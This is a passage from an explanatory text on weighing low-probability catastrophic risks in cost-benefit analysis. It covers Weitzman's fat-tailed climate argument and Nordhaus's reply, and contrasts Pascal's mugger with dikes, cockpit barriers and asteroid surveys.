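| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 | 1 in a million | 0.001 |
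| And so on without end | | | No limit | | About 0.1 in total |

If probabilities fall slowly as catastrophes get worse, each worse catastrophe adds about as much expected loss as the one before, so the total has no limit. Weitzman showed that, under his assumptions, the amount of consumption people would give up today to have one more unit in the future also has no limit. Martin and Pindyck avoided this problem by ruling out catastrophes that are too frequent or too severe.

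Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should spend everything it has on the climate by limiting the possible loss, using a value for human survival, similar to the value of a statistical life. The answer then depends heavily on the limit if probabilities fall slowly, but hardly at all if they fall quickly. In the example with slowly falling probabilities, the expected loss is about 0.29 if consumption cannot fall below a thousandth of today's level, and about 0.59 if it can fall to a millionth.

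The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only in the special case where extreme outcomes remain likely enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also pointed out that people do not act as if they would pay any price to make a catastrophe slightly less likely, since they accept small risks from asteroids and many other dangers. A climate catastrophe would also require society to keep failing to respond as evidence of the danger grew.

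Nordhaus's reply weakens the case for unlimited spending, but a limited loss in the tail can still be large enough to dominate the calculation, as Weitzman believed it was for climate change. If the expected loss had no limit, the calculation would stop being useful. Halving every probability would still leave an unlimited expected loss, so a government could not tell from the calculation whether it had achieved anything.

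### How ordinary rare risks differ

The measures in the earlier cases differ from the mugger's offer in their evidence, their effects and the size of the possible loss.

| | Evidence for the probability | Effect of the measure | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a dike | Records of high water | Engineers can calculate how height changes the risk | The people and property behind the dike |
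| Cockpit barriers | A few past attacks, so analysts use break-even rates | Tests can show how long a barrier delays an intruder | About $10 billion to $100 billion |
| Asteroid surveys | Counts of asteroids and their orbits | Astronomers can count the objects they find | At most, everyone alive, if analysts leave out future generations |
| Paying the mugger | The mugger's word | Nobody can check it before paying | Whatever the mugger chooses to say |

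A risk can belong in a cost-benefit calculation even if its probability is low. Few people object to including a 1 in 125,000 flood risk, because hydrologists can revise the probability when new records arrive, and the potential loss doesn't grow when they doubt it. Pascal's mugger, by contrast, hears Pascal's probability first and then chooses a reward large enough to make up for how low it is.

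These differences are matters of degree, and some serious proposals lack one or more of them. Estimates of the chance of an attack on an airliner rest on weak evidence, but the loss is limited and the barriers are cheap, so a break-even calculation can still be informative. The evidence for extreme climate change is much better than the evidence for the mugger's story, but nobody knows how bad the worst case would be. A plan to reduce a risk of extinction may have a measurable effect, but nearly all of its calculated benefit may depend on a guess about how many people will ever live.

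When one number dominates the result like this, analysts can recalculate without it. Newberry's highest estimate for the past asteroid surveys depends on the number of future lives, but he found that the surveys saved lives cheaply even when he counted only the people an impact would kill directly. A government that gave no weight to the distant future would still have had good reason to pay for them.
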